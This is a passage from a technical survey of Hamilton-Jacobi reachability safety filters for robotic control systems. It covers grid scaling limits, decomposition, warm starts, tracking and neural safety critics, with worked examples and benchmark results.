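| 10 | $10^{20}$ | 400 exabytes | 200,000 years |

The last two times are underestimates, because the card has only 20 gigabytes of memory. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Ganai and colleagues report that in practice engineers have used grid methods only on systems with at most six dimensions.

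### Finer and coarser grids

A finer grid also needs more time steps. Each update uses only nearby grid points, so the solver becomes unstable if the system can cross too much of a grid cell in one step. Weekly and Bayen keep

$$\frac{\alpha\,\Delta t}{\Delta x} \le 0.75$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time step, $\Delta x$ the grid spacing and $\alpha$ the highest speed at which the state can move across the grid. Halving the spacing therefore doubles the number of steps. With $N$ points for each of $n$ variables, the total work grows as $N^{n+1}$, so doubling the resolution in six dimensions takes 64 times the memory and 128 times the work. Weekly and Bayen's timings roughly follow this rule. In four dimensions, going from 31 to 51 points per variable should take 12 times as long, and it took 13.5 times as long.

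A coarse grid saves memory but loses accuracy. With 10 points per variable, a six-dimensional grid fits in 4 megabytes and a ten-dimensional one in 40 gigabytes, but the margin for numerical error has to be about as wide as the grid spacing. For the puck from the earlier examples, going from 100 points per variable to 10 widens the spacing from 0.1 to 1.1, and a margin in $V$ equal to the spacing then removes 31% of the safe set instead of 3%. The coarser grid could also miss an obstacle half a unit wide, because the obstacle can fit between grid points.

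### The size of reinforcement learning tasks

Many systems in reinforcement learning research far exceed these limits. The tasks that Ganai and colleagues survey include a simulated F-16 with 17 state variables, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah with 18, and a task by Yu and colleagues with 112, most of them distance readings from a laser scanner. At 10 points per variable, a grid for the half-cheetah would take up 4 exabytes. With 112 variables, a grid with only two points per variable would have $5 \times 10^{33}$ points. One method in the survey takes four colour images of 90 by 160 pixels as input, or 172,800 numbers.

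These counts can exaggerate the problem because an observation can have many more dimensions than the underlying state. Laser readings, for example, depend on the positions of the vehicle and the obstacles, which may take far fewer numbers to describe. But a filter that receives only the readings must either infer those positions or evaluate $V$ on the readings directly.

### Splitting a system into parts

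Engineers can sometimes avoid the large grid altogether. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, divide a system into self-contained subsystems. These are groups of variables whose future depends only on the group itself and the inputs. The groups may share variables, written $z_c$ here:

$$\dot z_1 = f_1(z_1, z_c, a), \qquad \dot z_2 = f_2(z_2, z_c, a), \qquad \dot z_c = f_c(z_c, a)$$

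One subsystem is $(z_1, z_c)$ and the other is $(z_2, z_c)$. For example, a car driving at constant speed has two position variables and a heading. The heading affects both positions, but neither position affects anything else, so the car splits into two systems with two variables each. At 251 points per variable, Chen and colleagues computed a backward reachable set in about 80 minutes for the whole car and about 30 seconds for the two parts, with indistinguishable results.

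A six-dimensional model of a quadrotor that can do backflips also splits into two parts, one for horizontal motion and one for vertical. Both motions depend on the tilt and its rate of change, so each part has those two variables plus its own position and speed. At 100 points per variable, the split reduces storage from 4 terabytes to 800 megabytes. A ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor near hover splits into two parts with four variables and one with two. This also reduces storage to about 800 megabytes, from 400 exabytes. The program can look up each part separately and combine the answers, so it never has to build the ten-dimensional table.

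The near-hover quadrotor model splits into separate subsystems because it assumes small tilts and treats vertical thrust as independent of them. A tilted quadrotor loses some lift, so the disturbance bound has to cover that loss and anything else the model omits.

### Worked example: a puck on a table

Let the puck slide in two directions. Its state is now $(x, v_x, y, v_y)$, and the controller chooses two accelerations, $a_x$ and $a_y$, each between −0.5 and 0.5. All four state variables have to stay within ±5, so $h = \max\{h_x, h_y\}$, where $h_x$ and $h_y$ are the constraint functions for the two directions. Let $J_x$ and $J_y$ be the worst values they reach along a trajectory. Since $a_x$ affects only $J_x$ and $a_y$ affects only $J_y$,

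$$V = \min_{a_x,\,a_y} \max\{J_x, J_y\} = \max\Big\{\min_{a_x} J_x,\ \min_{a_y} J_y\Big\} = \max\{V_x, V_y\}$$

The combination is exact and uses two grids with 20,000 points in total instead of one with 100 million. The safe set has a four-dimensional volume of $(40\sqrt{10}/3)^2 \approx 1{,}778$, or 18% of the constraint set's volume of 10,000. The argument would also hold with separate gusts in the two directions.

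Now suppose a single thruster produces both accelerations, so that $a_x^2 + a_y^2 \le 0.5^2$. The puck can still brake at 0.5 in either direction, but not in both at once. If it starts at $x = y = 1$ with speed 2 in both directions, each direction considered alone allows it to just stop at 5, so $\max\{V_x, V_y\} = 0$, which wrongly classifies the state as safe. The best available braking is $0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.354$ in each direction, which lets the puck reach 6.66 in both, so the true $V$ is 1.66.

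He, Mariappan and colleagues (2025) study these errors, called leaking corners, in *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*. They prove a condition that must hold wherever a leak occurs, use it to find suspect states, and correct the value function locally. A simpler remedy is to give each direction a fixed share of the thrust, 0.354. Every state that passes is then safe, but the result is conservative. For example, the split analysis rejects a puck at $x = 1$ with $v_x = 2$ that is at rest in the $y$ direction, even though it could stop at $x = 5$ by using the whole thruster. The accepted volume is 1,257, and the volume of the true safe set lies between this and the optimistic 1,778.

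Avoiding a pillar raises a different problem, because the puck fails only if it is inside the pillar's $x$ range and $y$ range at the same time. Chen and colleagues prove that the backward reachable sets for $x$ and $y$, which concern a single moment, can be combined exactly if there is no disturbance. The puck misses the pillar at that moment if it is outside either range. If one gust acts on both directions, the result is conservative, because each direction is computed with its own worst-case gust.

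Backward reachable tubes do not combine exactly, even without gusts. A fast puck might be unable to avoid crossing the pillar's range of $x$ between seconds 2 and 3 and its range of $y$ between seconds 5 and 6. The puck misses the pillar but belongs to both tubes, so combining them gives a false alarm.

To keep the timing, Chen and colleagues combine the sets for each moment and then take the union over all moments. This union can miss states from which the controller can delay a failure but not prevent it. They offer a proof that it misses nothing as long as no set is empty, but that condition is too weak. Suppose each train on a line has a fixed number $k$ and must travel at between $k$ and $2k$ metres per second, and failure means being on a certain one-metre stretch of track. A train with $k = 1$ that is 9 metres short of the stretch will certainly cross it, but at no single moment is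 it certain to be there, so the union leaves it out. The condition still holds because a parked train on the stretch, with $k = 0$, keeps every set non-empty. An engineer who uses such a union in a filter therefore needs to check separately that it is complete.

### Treating some states as disturbances

When a system doesn't split, an engineer can cut a connection and let the opponent control the missing variable. Suppose the puck's motion in the $y$ direction slightly affects its motion in the $x$ direction:

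$$\dot v_x = a_x + 0.02\,v_y$$

The $x$ part now depends on $v_y$, which belongs to the $y$ part. But $v_y$ has to stay within ±5, so the extra term is never larger than 0.1, and we can treat it as a disturbance of that size to the $x$ part. The safe area of the $x$ part then falls from 42.2 to 37.7, as in the earlier example with gusts. The filter for the $y$ part already keeps $v_y$ within ±3.16, and using this tighter bound gives an area of 39.4.

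The result is conservative because the real $v_y$ cannot jump from one extreme to the other. With a coupling of 0.1 instead of 0.02, the first bound would equal the puck's full braking power and leave no safe set. Bansal and colleagues describe methods of this kind for general nonlinear systems, including one that lets the engineer get a less conservative result by computing for longer.

### Finding V at one state with the Hopf formula

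A filter needs $V$ only near the current state, and for linear dynamics the Hopf formula can find it there without a grid. Suppose there is no disturbance, $h$ is convex, and only the value of $h$ at the final time $T$ counts. Then

$$V(s,t) = \max_p\Big\{\,p \cdot z - h^*(p) + \int_t^T \min_{a \in A}\, p \cdot B_\tau a \; d\tau\Big\}$$

Here $z$ is the state the system would reach at time $T$ without control, $B_\tau a$ is the effect of an action $a$ at time $\tau$ on that state, and $h^*(p) = \max_s\{p \cdot s - h(s)\}$. The unknown $p$ has one entry per state variable, so a ten-dimensional system requires a search over ten numbers instead of a table with $10^{20}$ entries.

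For the puck in one direction with only the position limit, $h = |x| - 5$. With $\tau$ units of time remaining, the formula reduces to a search over a single number:

$$V = \max_{|p| \le 1}\Big\{\,p\,(x + v\tau) - 5 - |p|\,\frac{\tau^2}{4}\Big\}$$

At position 4 and speed 2, with $\tau = 4$, the best choice is $p = 1$, which gives $12 - 5 - 4 = 3$. The grid method gave the same value.

A safety analysis also has to consider every earlier moment. Taking the largest result over all horizons gives the right answer for this puck, but in general it can be too low, for the same reason that a union of reachable sets can be incomplete. Disturbances can also give the search several local maxima, and a program that stops at the wrong one computes a $V$ that is too low and may accept an unsafe state. Bansal and colleagues mention running the search from several starting points, which makes this error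 less likely but does not rule it out.

Weekly and Bayen describe recent extensions to nonlinear systems. These extensions replace the dynamics with a linear model, bound the model's error, and treat that error as another disturbance. The guarantee still holds in high dimensions, but the result becomes more conservative as the error bound grows.

### Reusing an earlier solution

A warm start reduces the number of time steps but not the number of grid points. The computation reaches the exact $V$ if its first guess is nowhere above $V$. Otherwise, it may reject safe states but never accepts unsafe ones. An old solution meets the condition for exactness if the problem has since become harder, because a larger failure set, weaker actuators or a stronger disturbance can only raise $V$.

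In the 2019 experiments by Herbert and colleagues, a warm start after an increase in the disturbance took 7.7 seconds on a two-dimensional system, compared with 21.4 seconds from scratch. When the disturbance decreased, the warm start was slower, at 11.7 seconds instead of 6.0. Even then, its intermediate results are all conservative, so the program can stop early, whereas a computation that starts from $h$ is too optimistic until it converges. For the ten-dimensional quadrotor, split into its three parts, updating the result after a 5% increase in mass and a 50% increase in the horizontal wind limit took 2.8 hours with a warm start, compared with about 3.7 hours from scratch.

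*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) combined decomposition and warm starts with a coarse grid, whose solution becomes the first guess for a fine grid. Decomposition reduced the quadrotor's grid from about $10^{17}$ points to 5.76 million for each four-dimensional part. The table gives the time to update one of these parts on a 2015 laptop after the estimated wind had changed.

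| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Decomposition only | 5,752 seconds |
| With a warm start | 659 seconds |
| With a warm start and a coarse grid first | 42 seconds |

Updating all three parts one after another took about two minutes, and averaged 207 seconds in simulated flights. This is fast enough for a gradual change in the weather but not for a sudden gust.

### Planning with a simple model

Bansal and colleagues describe FaSTrack (Fast and Safe Tracking), which separates path planning from the vehicle's detailed dynamics. A planner moves an imaginary point through the map using a simple model, and the real vehicle follows. Before the flight, a reachability analysis treats the planner as an opponent and computes the farthest the vehicle can get from the point under the worst possible planner moves and wind. During the flight, the planner keeps the point at least that far from every obstacle,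 and a controller derived from $V$ keeps the vehicle within that distance of the point.

Suppose the puck follows a point that moves along a line at up to speed $W$ and can reverse instantly. The worst case occurs when the puck is trailing by the maximum distance $E$ at speed $W$ and the point turns back. They now approach each other at a relative speed of $2W$. At an acceleration of 0.5, the puck needs a relative distance of $(2W)^2/(2 \times 0.5) = 4W^2$ to match the point's new velocity, so it ends up $4W^2 - E$ away on the other side. This must not exceed $E$, so the smallest possible bound is

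$$E = 2W^2$$

At a planning speed of 1, the point has to stay 2 units from every obstacle, but at half that speed, half a unit is enough. A fast planner therefore cannot use narrow gaps that the puck could pass through safely at a lower speed.

The vehicle's analysis no longer includes the obstacles, so a robot can use the same bound in a building it has never seen. Bansal and colleagues show a ten-dimensional quadrotor model following a three-dimensional path through a cluttered space that it discovers on the way. The curse of dimensionality remains, because tracking replaces the quadrotor's position with its position relative to the point it follows, which leaves ten variables. The advance computation therefore still needs a technique such as decomposition. A learned task policy also has less freedom than it would with an ordinary filter. It can choose the path in place of the planner,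 but it can't choose the motor commands.

### Faster hardware

Weekly and Bayen's solver computes $V$ between 5.9 and 17.5 times as fast as an established library on the same graphics card. The table compares the workstation card with the small onboard computer.

| Problem | Points per variable | Workstation | Onboard computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in constant wind, 2 variables | 200 | 147 per second | 54 per second |
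| Pursuit, 3 variables | 51 | 112 per second | 35 per second |
| Pursuit, 3 variables | 101 | 10 per second | 3 per second |
| Pursuit, 4 variables | 31 | 61 per second | 19 per second |

The four-dimensional grid is coarse, and its result depends on numerical details. With default settings, the solver's unsafe region was 7.1% to 7.5% smaller than the library's. Most of the gap came from differences in how the two programs extend $V$ beyond the edge of the grid and how much they smooth it. When both programs used the same settings, the difference was at most 0.6%.

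Faster hardware reduces the time per grid point, but not the number of points. Because the work grows as $N^{n+1}$, a program that runs 17.5 times as fast can use $17.5^{1/(n+1)}$ times as many points per variable in the same time. That is 77% more in four dimensions, 50% more in six and 30% more in ten. Adding one variable with 100 grid points multiplies the work by at least 100, so even a millionfold speed-up would allow only three more variables. Weekly and Bayen write that such speed-ups "only move the constants", and they recommend decomposition or learned approximations above four dimensions. Neural networks can represent $V$ without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports results on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions.

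## Approximating the safety value function with neural networks

A neural network needs far less memory than a grid. For a problem with ten state variables, Feng and colleagues approximate $V$ with 16 networks of roughly 4 million weights each. The networks take up about 270 megabytes in total, whereas a grid with 100 points per variable would take up 400 exabytes. A network that approximates $V$ or its state-action version $Q$ is called a safety critic.

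The network is hard to train because nobody knows the correct values of $V$ for large systems to use as examples. Researchers can instead penalise the network wherever it violates the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which requires a model of the dynamics. Or they can train it on simulated experience with a version of the recursion for $V$, which requires only recorded state transitions.

### Penalising violations of the equation

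Bansal and Tomlin introduced the best-known method of the first kind, DeepReach, in 2021. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, describe how it represents the value function:

$$V_\theta(s,t) = h(s) + (T - t)\,\Pi_\theta(s,t)$$

Here $\Pi_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. At the final time $T$, the second term is zero, so $V_\theta = h$ for any weights. For the puck at position 4 and speed 2, with 4 units of time remaining, $h$ is −1 and $V$ is 3, so the network should output 1.

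During training, a program picks random states and times, computes the derivatives of $V_\theta$ there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the residual:

$$\Big|\max\Big\{h - V_\theta,\ \ \frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t} + \min_{a}\max_{d}\ \nabla V_\theta \cdot f\Big\}\Big|$$

Like the recursion, the equation has false solutions, such as a large constant, and only the condition at the final time $T$ rules them out. DeepReach therefore trains first on times close to $T$ and gradually adds earlier ones, so that each stage builds on values that are already roughly right.

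Small residuals can still add up, so a residual of 0.05 at every moment can grow into an error of 0.4 in $V$ over an eight-second horizon. The method also depends on accurate gradients, which are hard to learn where $V$ has kinks. DeepReach uses sine functions inside the network because they represent derivatives well, but Feng and colleagues report that such networks can be unstable to train. The learned function had strong ripples near the sharp edges of a gate that a drone had to fly through. DeepReachMPC, a 2025 successor, adds training examples from simulated trajectories planned by an optimiser.

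### Sampling near the boundary

Most randomly chosen states are either clearly safe or clearly bound to fail, so they give the network little information about where the boundary of the safe set lies. Dallas and colleagues generate training states on the boundary itself. They use the fact that a trajectory that barely avoids failure must touch the edge of the constraint set while moving parallel to it, because otherwise it would cross.

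Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical set of conditions for optimal control, turns this observation into equations. It adds a vector $p$, the costate, which records how sensitive the outcome is to each state variable. In the sign convention used here, and without a disturbance, the trajectory ends at a state where

$$h = 0, \qquad p = \nabla h, \qquad p \cdot f = 0$$

and before that it follows

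$$\dot p = -\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\Big)^{\!\top} p, \qquad a = \arg\min_{a \in A}\ p \cdot f$$

The program finds end points that satisfy the first line, then integrates the equations backward in time and collects the states along the way.

For the puck, this method recovers the exact boundary of the safe set. Near the right-hand limit, $h = x - 5$, so $p = (1, 0)$ at the end point and $p \cdot f = v$. The end point is therefore position 5 at speed 0. Under full braking, the puck's speed $\tau$ units of time before it reaches that point is $0.5\tau$, and its position is $5 - 0.25\tau^2$. All of these states satisfy $x + v^2 = 5$, which is the equation of the boundary.

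Pontryagin's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so some of the generated trajectories may lie off the boundary. These trajectories waste samples but don't introduce incorrect training targets, since they only determine where the program evaluates the residual. The argument also assumes that the control varies smoothly. A system that can change its velocity instantly could move straight toward the edge and stop exactly on it.

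Dallas and colleagues used the method to train a filter with eight state variables for a human-driven car at the limits of its grip. In simulation and on a real car, boundary sampling made training faster and reduced failures, and the filter took about 3 milliseconds per decision.

### Learning from experience

The second approach, temporal-difference learning, uses the recursion for $V$ instead of the differential equation. A simulator or a real robot supplies transitions, each with a state, an action, the value of $h$ and the next state. For each transition, the program computes a target from the network's estimate at the next state and moves the estimate at the current state towards that target.

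Without a disturbance, the target is $\max\{h(s), \min_a V(s')\}$. The function $BV$ gives this target at every state $s$. If two candidate functions $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so do $BV$ and $BW$, because taking a minimum over actions or a maximum with $h$ cannot increase the largest difference between them. But that difference may not shrink. For example, if $h$ never exceeds 4, the update leaves the constant functions 5 and 6 unchanged, so they stay 1 apart.

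A grid program avoids the problem by starting from $h$. This isn't reliable for a network, because every training step introduces new errors, and an estimate that is too high everywhere would never decrease.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues solved this in 2019 with a discounted backup, which Ganai and colleagues give as

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\,\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a} V(s')\Big\}$$

The right-hand side is $(1-\gamma)h + \gamma BV$. The first term is the same for any two candidate functions, so it cancels when their updates are subtracted, and a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ between the candidates shrinks to at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. The update is therefore a contraction and, as Herbert and colleagues note, the effect of an incorrect initial guess fades. If every state is safe with $h = -1$ and the initial guess is 10 everywhere, the estimate after $k$ rounds is $-1 + 11\gamma^k$.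 With $\gamma = 0.99$, it drops below 0 after 239 rounds.

The critic usually approximates $Q(s,a)$, which lets a program compare actions without a model. A second network learns the action that minimises $Q$ and serves as the fallback policy. The 2019 experiments included a lunar lander and the 18-variable half-cheetah.

### How discounting hides a distant crash

Suppose a crash is certain, with $h = -1$ until it happens and $h = 1$ from then on. Let $V_k$ be the discounted value $k$ steps before the crash, so $V_0 = 1$. The backup gives

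$$V_k = -(1-\gamma) + \gamma V_{k-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V_k = -1 + 2\gamma^k$$

We can interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. The episode then lasts until the crash with probability $\gamma^k$ and scores 1. Otherwise it ends early and scores −1.

The true value is 1 at every step, but the discounted value becomes negative once $\gamma^k < 1/2$. The critic then classifies the state as safe even though failure is unavoidable.

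| $\gamma$ | Crash labelled safe from | At 20 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps away | 0.35 seconds |
| 0.99 | 69 steps away | 3.5 seconds |
| 0.999 | 693 steps away | 35 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps away | 5.8 minutes |

Discounting can only make a state look safer than it is. It mixes the worst future value of $h$ with the present value, which is never higher, so the discounted value can't exceed the true $V$. An exact discounted critic would classify every safe state as safe, but also some unsafe ones.

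With discounting, the size of a violation matters as well as its sign. If $h$ is $-m$ before the crash and $c$ after it, the value $k$ steps before the crash is $-m + (m + c)\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $m = 1$ and a shallow violation of $c = 0.1$, this value is negative 10 steps before the crash, so the critic classifies the state as safe. Violations from states just outside the true safe set are all shallow, so the discounted safe set extends beyond the true boundary for any $\gamma$ below 1. Making $h$ rise steeply at a violation can reduce this bias, although it would not change the safe set under exact reachability.

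El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount differently. They multiply each future value of the margin by a weight that shrinks with time, as Choi and colleagues did with a weight that grows. For avoidance, the backup becomes

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \gamma \min_{a} V(s')\Big\}$$

This is also a contraction, and multiplying by a positive weight doesn't change a value's sign. The value $k$ steps before the crash is now $\gamma^k$, which is positive however far away the crash is. El-Hajj and colleagues prove their results for reaching a target and state that avoidance is analogous.

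For a learned critic, however, the exact sign may be of little use. Over an unlimited horizon, the weighted margin of a safe trajectory shrinks towards 0, so every safe state has a value of exactly 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 500 steps before a certain crash has a value of 0.0066, so a network error of 0.01 can hide the difference between that state and a safe one. The smooth filters described earlier also depend on how far $V$ is below 0, and this version of $V$ no longer contains that information.

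### Raising the discount factor and looking further ahead

The usual remedy is to start with a low $\gamma$ and raise it during training. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the true $V$. The low initial $\gamma$ lets the network correct its large early errors quickly, and later stages start from an estimate that is already close.

Starting with a high $\gamma$ would be slow. An error halves after $k$ rounds of updates, where $\gamma^k = 1/2$, and the same $k$ is how many steps ahead the crash in the example must be for the value function to start missing it. This $k$ is 69 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 693 for $\gamma = 0.999$, so looking ten times as far ahead takes about ten times as many updates.

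Information about a crash also travels slowly, because each update carries it back only one step. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) instead computes targets over many steps. It draws a random number of steps $n$ and records the highest $h$ over those steps. With probability $\delta^n$, the target also includes the critic's estimate at the state reached after $n$ steps. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the average $n$, which is $1/(1-\lambda)$.

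With $\lambda = \delta = 0.99$, the longer targets improve both speed and accuracy. Each update multiplies errors by at most 0.50 instead of 0.99, and in the crash example the critic is wrong only in states at least 167 steps from the crash, up from 69. Raising $\lambda$ towards 1 removes the remaining bias.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot with 37 joints. The critic had to predict whether a given walking policy would lead to a failure, a narrower question than whether any policy could avoid one. For each critic, the table shows the share of states leading to a failure that it labelled as safe.

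| Task | Discounted one-step backup | Multi-step targets |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on flat ground | 49.3% | 0.2% |
| Balance on slopes and stairs | 59.7% | 6.5% |
| Balance and avoid moving obstacles | 60.5% | 6.1% |

Raising the one-step critic's $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training was not enough to fix its poor performance. The paper attributes this to the slow spread of information rather than the discount, citing a run with $\lambda = 0$ that did about as badly. But with $\lambda = 0$, the paper's target equals, on average, the discounted backup with $\gamma = \delta$, so that run can't separate the two causes.

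The advantage was smaller on recordings from the real robot. In the balance test, the multi-step critic missed 20% of unsafe states, compared with 45% for the one-step critic. When people threw balls at the robot, the rates were 31% and 72%. Targets averaging only two steps did slightly better than long ones in the balance test, possibly because noisy sensor readings made the distant future hard to predict.

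### Training against a learned opponent

A safety guarantee must hold for the worst possible disturbance, but recorded transitions mostly show typical ones. If a gust causes a crash once in a thousand tries, with $h = 1$ after the crash and −1 otherwise, a critic that averages over outcomes learns a value of −0.998 and labels the state safe. Ganai and colleagues similarly note that in a random environment, the backup yields an expected worst cost, which is not a useful basis for a hard constraint.

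Adversarial training replaces the random disturbance with a policy that tries to cause a failure. The target becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\,\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a}\max_{d}\ V(s')\Big\}$$

ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety), which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac published in 2023, trains a controller, a disturbance policy and a critic together. The largest system Ganai and colleagues list for it has five state variables. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same family in which the disturbance policy receives the controller's action as an input. This is the discrete-time form of the rule that lets the disturbance move second.

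Rao and colleagues prove that the discounted update is a contraction for any fixed pair of policies, but neither policy is fixed during adversarial training. Feng and colleagues call this a moving-target problem, because the controller and the disturbance adapt to each other while both depend on a critic that is also changing.

A learned opponent may also be too weak. Suppose gusts can change the puck's acceleration by up to 0.1, but the disturbance policy has learned to use only half of that. The critic is then trained as if the puck could always brake at 0.45, so at speed 2 it classifies positions up to 0.56 as safe. If the puck starts at 0.56 and meets the worst real gust, it brakes at only 0.4 and stops at 5.56, beyond the limit of 5. The training data would not reveal the error because it contains no gusts of that strength.

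### Learning a filter without a model

Ordinary reinforcement learning can separate safe states from doomed ones without special backups if the penalty for crashing grows with the time of the crash. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) explain that a fixed penalty fails because discounting shrinks it when the crash is far off, which blurs the line between safe and doomed states. They set the penalty for a crash at time $t$ to $1/(\gamma^t(1-\gamma))$ and give a reward between 0 and 1 for each safe step. The total value is then positive for safe states and negative for doomed ones.

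The growing penalty makes learning harder for the network. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is about 100 for a crash at the start of an episode and about 15,000 for one at step 500. Sue and colleagues therefore limit the length of episodes, and they suggest raising the filter's threshold above 0 to allow for errors in the learned values. They tested the filter on a double integrator, a simple car and a real soft robotic limb.

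Their filter switches abruptly between the task policy and the safest action. Filtering smoothly requires knowing how each action changes $V$, which normally requires a model. *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) learns this from data as well. One network approximates the discounted $V$, and another its rate of change, $u(s) \cdot a + b(s)$, which is linear in the action for systems driven by forces or torques. The filter uses these estimates in the quadratic program described earlier, which limits how fast $V$ may rise.

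Kim and Kim prove that the update for each network is a contraction when the other network is fixed. During training, they raise the per-step discount factor from about 0.905 to 0.9999. On a double integrator, the learned $V$ matched the exact solution, including its sharp jumps.

They then trained task policies with the filter in place. On an inverted double pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, the filtered policies earned higher rewards and failed much less often than policies trained with a penalty or with the learned filter of Lavanakul and colleagues. A switching version of their filter also did worse. The hopping robot's foot contacts violate the method's smoothness assumptions. In 0.23% of a million filter calls for this robot, no action met the limit on the rise of $V$, so the filter applied the action that it predicted would improve safety fastest.

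The robots still failed during training. A filter learned from experience, with no prior information about the dynamics, needs data from some failures or near failures before it can predict them. If the hardware can't survive a crash, the filter has to be trained in a simulator, and the simulator's errors then affect the filter.

### Training on the filter's own behaviour

A critic may be accurate on its training data but wrong in the states that the filtered system visits. Kim and Kim reduce this mismatch by collecting their data with the filter switched on. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* drops $V$. Its main filter is a network that adds a correction to the actions of an already trained task policy, which moves objects in a robot hand. During training, the filter receives a reward for every step on which the hand still holds the object, and larger corrections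 reduce the reward.

The researchers compared this filter with two that use a critic trained on the discounted backup. All three were applied to the same policy in simulation as it moved a rubber duck through 50 successive goals in each of 1,024 trials.

| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Learned correction | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Critic, smooth filter | 82.0% | 4.8% |
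| Critic, switching filter | 79.3% | 8.2% |

On the real hand, with motion capture and four objects, the learned correction reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, but the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%.

The simulated comparison covers one object, and the filters used different training algorithms, so the gap may not be due to the safety critic alone. The learned correction also lacks the properties that make reachability attractive. It produces no safe set to compare with the reachability equation, and it is trained around one task policy, so it may not work if that policy changes.

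### A method without value gradients

The method that Feng and colleagues published in September 2026 combines the two approaches. Like DeepReach, it works backward from the final time, where $V = h$ is known exactly. Like the experience-based methods, it uses simulated steps in place of derivatives, so it needs a simulator but no formula for the dynamics. It divides the horizon into short windows, each with its own networks, and trains the last window first:

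1. For a sampled state, simulate one step with a control input at its maximum and one with it at its minimum, keeping the other inputs at a baseline. Compare the values of $V$ at the two resulting states and keep the safer setting. Repeat for every control input, and do the opposite for every disturbance.
2. Train a policy network to imitate these choices.
3. Train the critic on an equal mix of two kinds of target. One uses a single step with the actions from step 1, and the other follows the policy network for up to five steps.
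4. When a window is complete, simulate trajectories to its end and correct the critic against the results. States that the critic labelled safe but that led to failure count extra.
5. Freeze the window's networks and use them as the final condition for the window before it.

Testing only the extreme values of the actions and disturbances is enough in continuous time when both enter the dynamics linearly, as in the earlier example with two drivers. It also reduces the game between controller and disturbance to a series of simple comparisons, which avoids the moving-target problem. Because the horizon is finite and its end is known, the method needs no discount, so later crashes count as much as earlier ones.

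The main tests had no disturbance. In the narrow passage problem, two cars must pass a stranded vehicle from opposite directions within eight seconds, and one of them must give way early. In the gate problem, a quadrotor must avoid the frame of a gate and stay within speed limits. The last two problems are artificial networks in which one variable influences all the others. These networks can be split into small parts, so the exact answer is known. The baselines were DeepReachMPC and a reinforcement learning method, which was ISAACS for every problem except the narrow passage.

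| Problem and measure | State variables | Gradient-free | DeepReachMPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow passage, success | 10 | 99.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Quadrotor gate, success | 13 | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Network, bad states accepted | 40 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 23.3% |
| Network, bad states accepted | 80 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 25.6% |

The quadrotor's low success rate is less bad than it looks, because failure is unavoidable from most random starting states. A carefully tuned sampling-based planner had a success rate of 2.1%. ISAACS accepted 68% of all states as safe, but its own policy failed from every state it accepted.

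The improvement over DeepReachMPC is large when the horizon is long or the boundary has sharp edges, but negligible in the 80-dimensional problem. That problem has a simple structure, so its dimension is a poor measure of its difficulty. The results are only weak evidence against adversarial training in general, because ISAACS is designed to handle disturbances and these problems had none.

Two smaller tests did include an opponent. In a four-dimensional game in which a person tries to collide with a robot, the method wrongly accepted 206 of 20,000 states, compared with 1,569 for a grid solver that had numerical errors. In a ten-dimensional chase, two learned pursuers caught an evader controlled by a standard planner in 88% of trials, while pursuers controlled by the same planner caught it in 36%.

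Splitting the horizon into windows matters most. With a single network for the whole horizon, success in the narrow passage fell from 99.7% to 9.3%, and without the correction in step 4 it fell to 66%. Success also dropped to 79% when the time step was lengthened to 0.3 seconds. Real control loops hold each action for a whole step, so the best action may lie between the extremes. On a narrow ridge, for instance, steering fully in either direction for one long step could end in a fall.

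### Racing with 16,390 inputs

Feng and colleagues also trained a filter for a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with a top speed of 10 metres per second. The critic has 16,390 inputs: a 128-by-128-pixel overhead map of the track around the car, the time, four measurements of the car's motion and steering, and the expected strength of the disturbance. The car has only seven state variables, and the map mainly provides the shape of the track. During training, the disturbance pushed the car sideways and weakened its steering and acceleration.

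Training on 20 tracks took about an hour. The filter then supervised a deliberately poor controller in 50 trials of 40 seconds.

| | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Average speed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tracks | 56% | 0% | 9.25 m/s |
| New tracks | 48% | 0% | 9.17 m/s |

If all 50 trials were on one type of track, zero collisions is still compatible with a true collision rate of almost 6% per trial, so the result is a strong improvement but not a guarantee. The filter's safety threshold was also higher than the critic's own and was set using a statistical test of the trained network.

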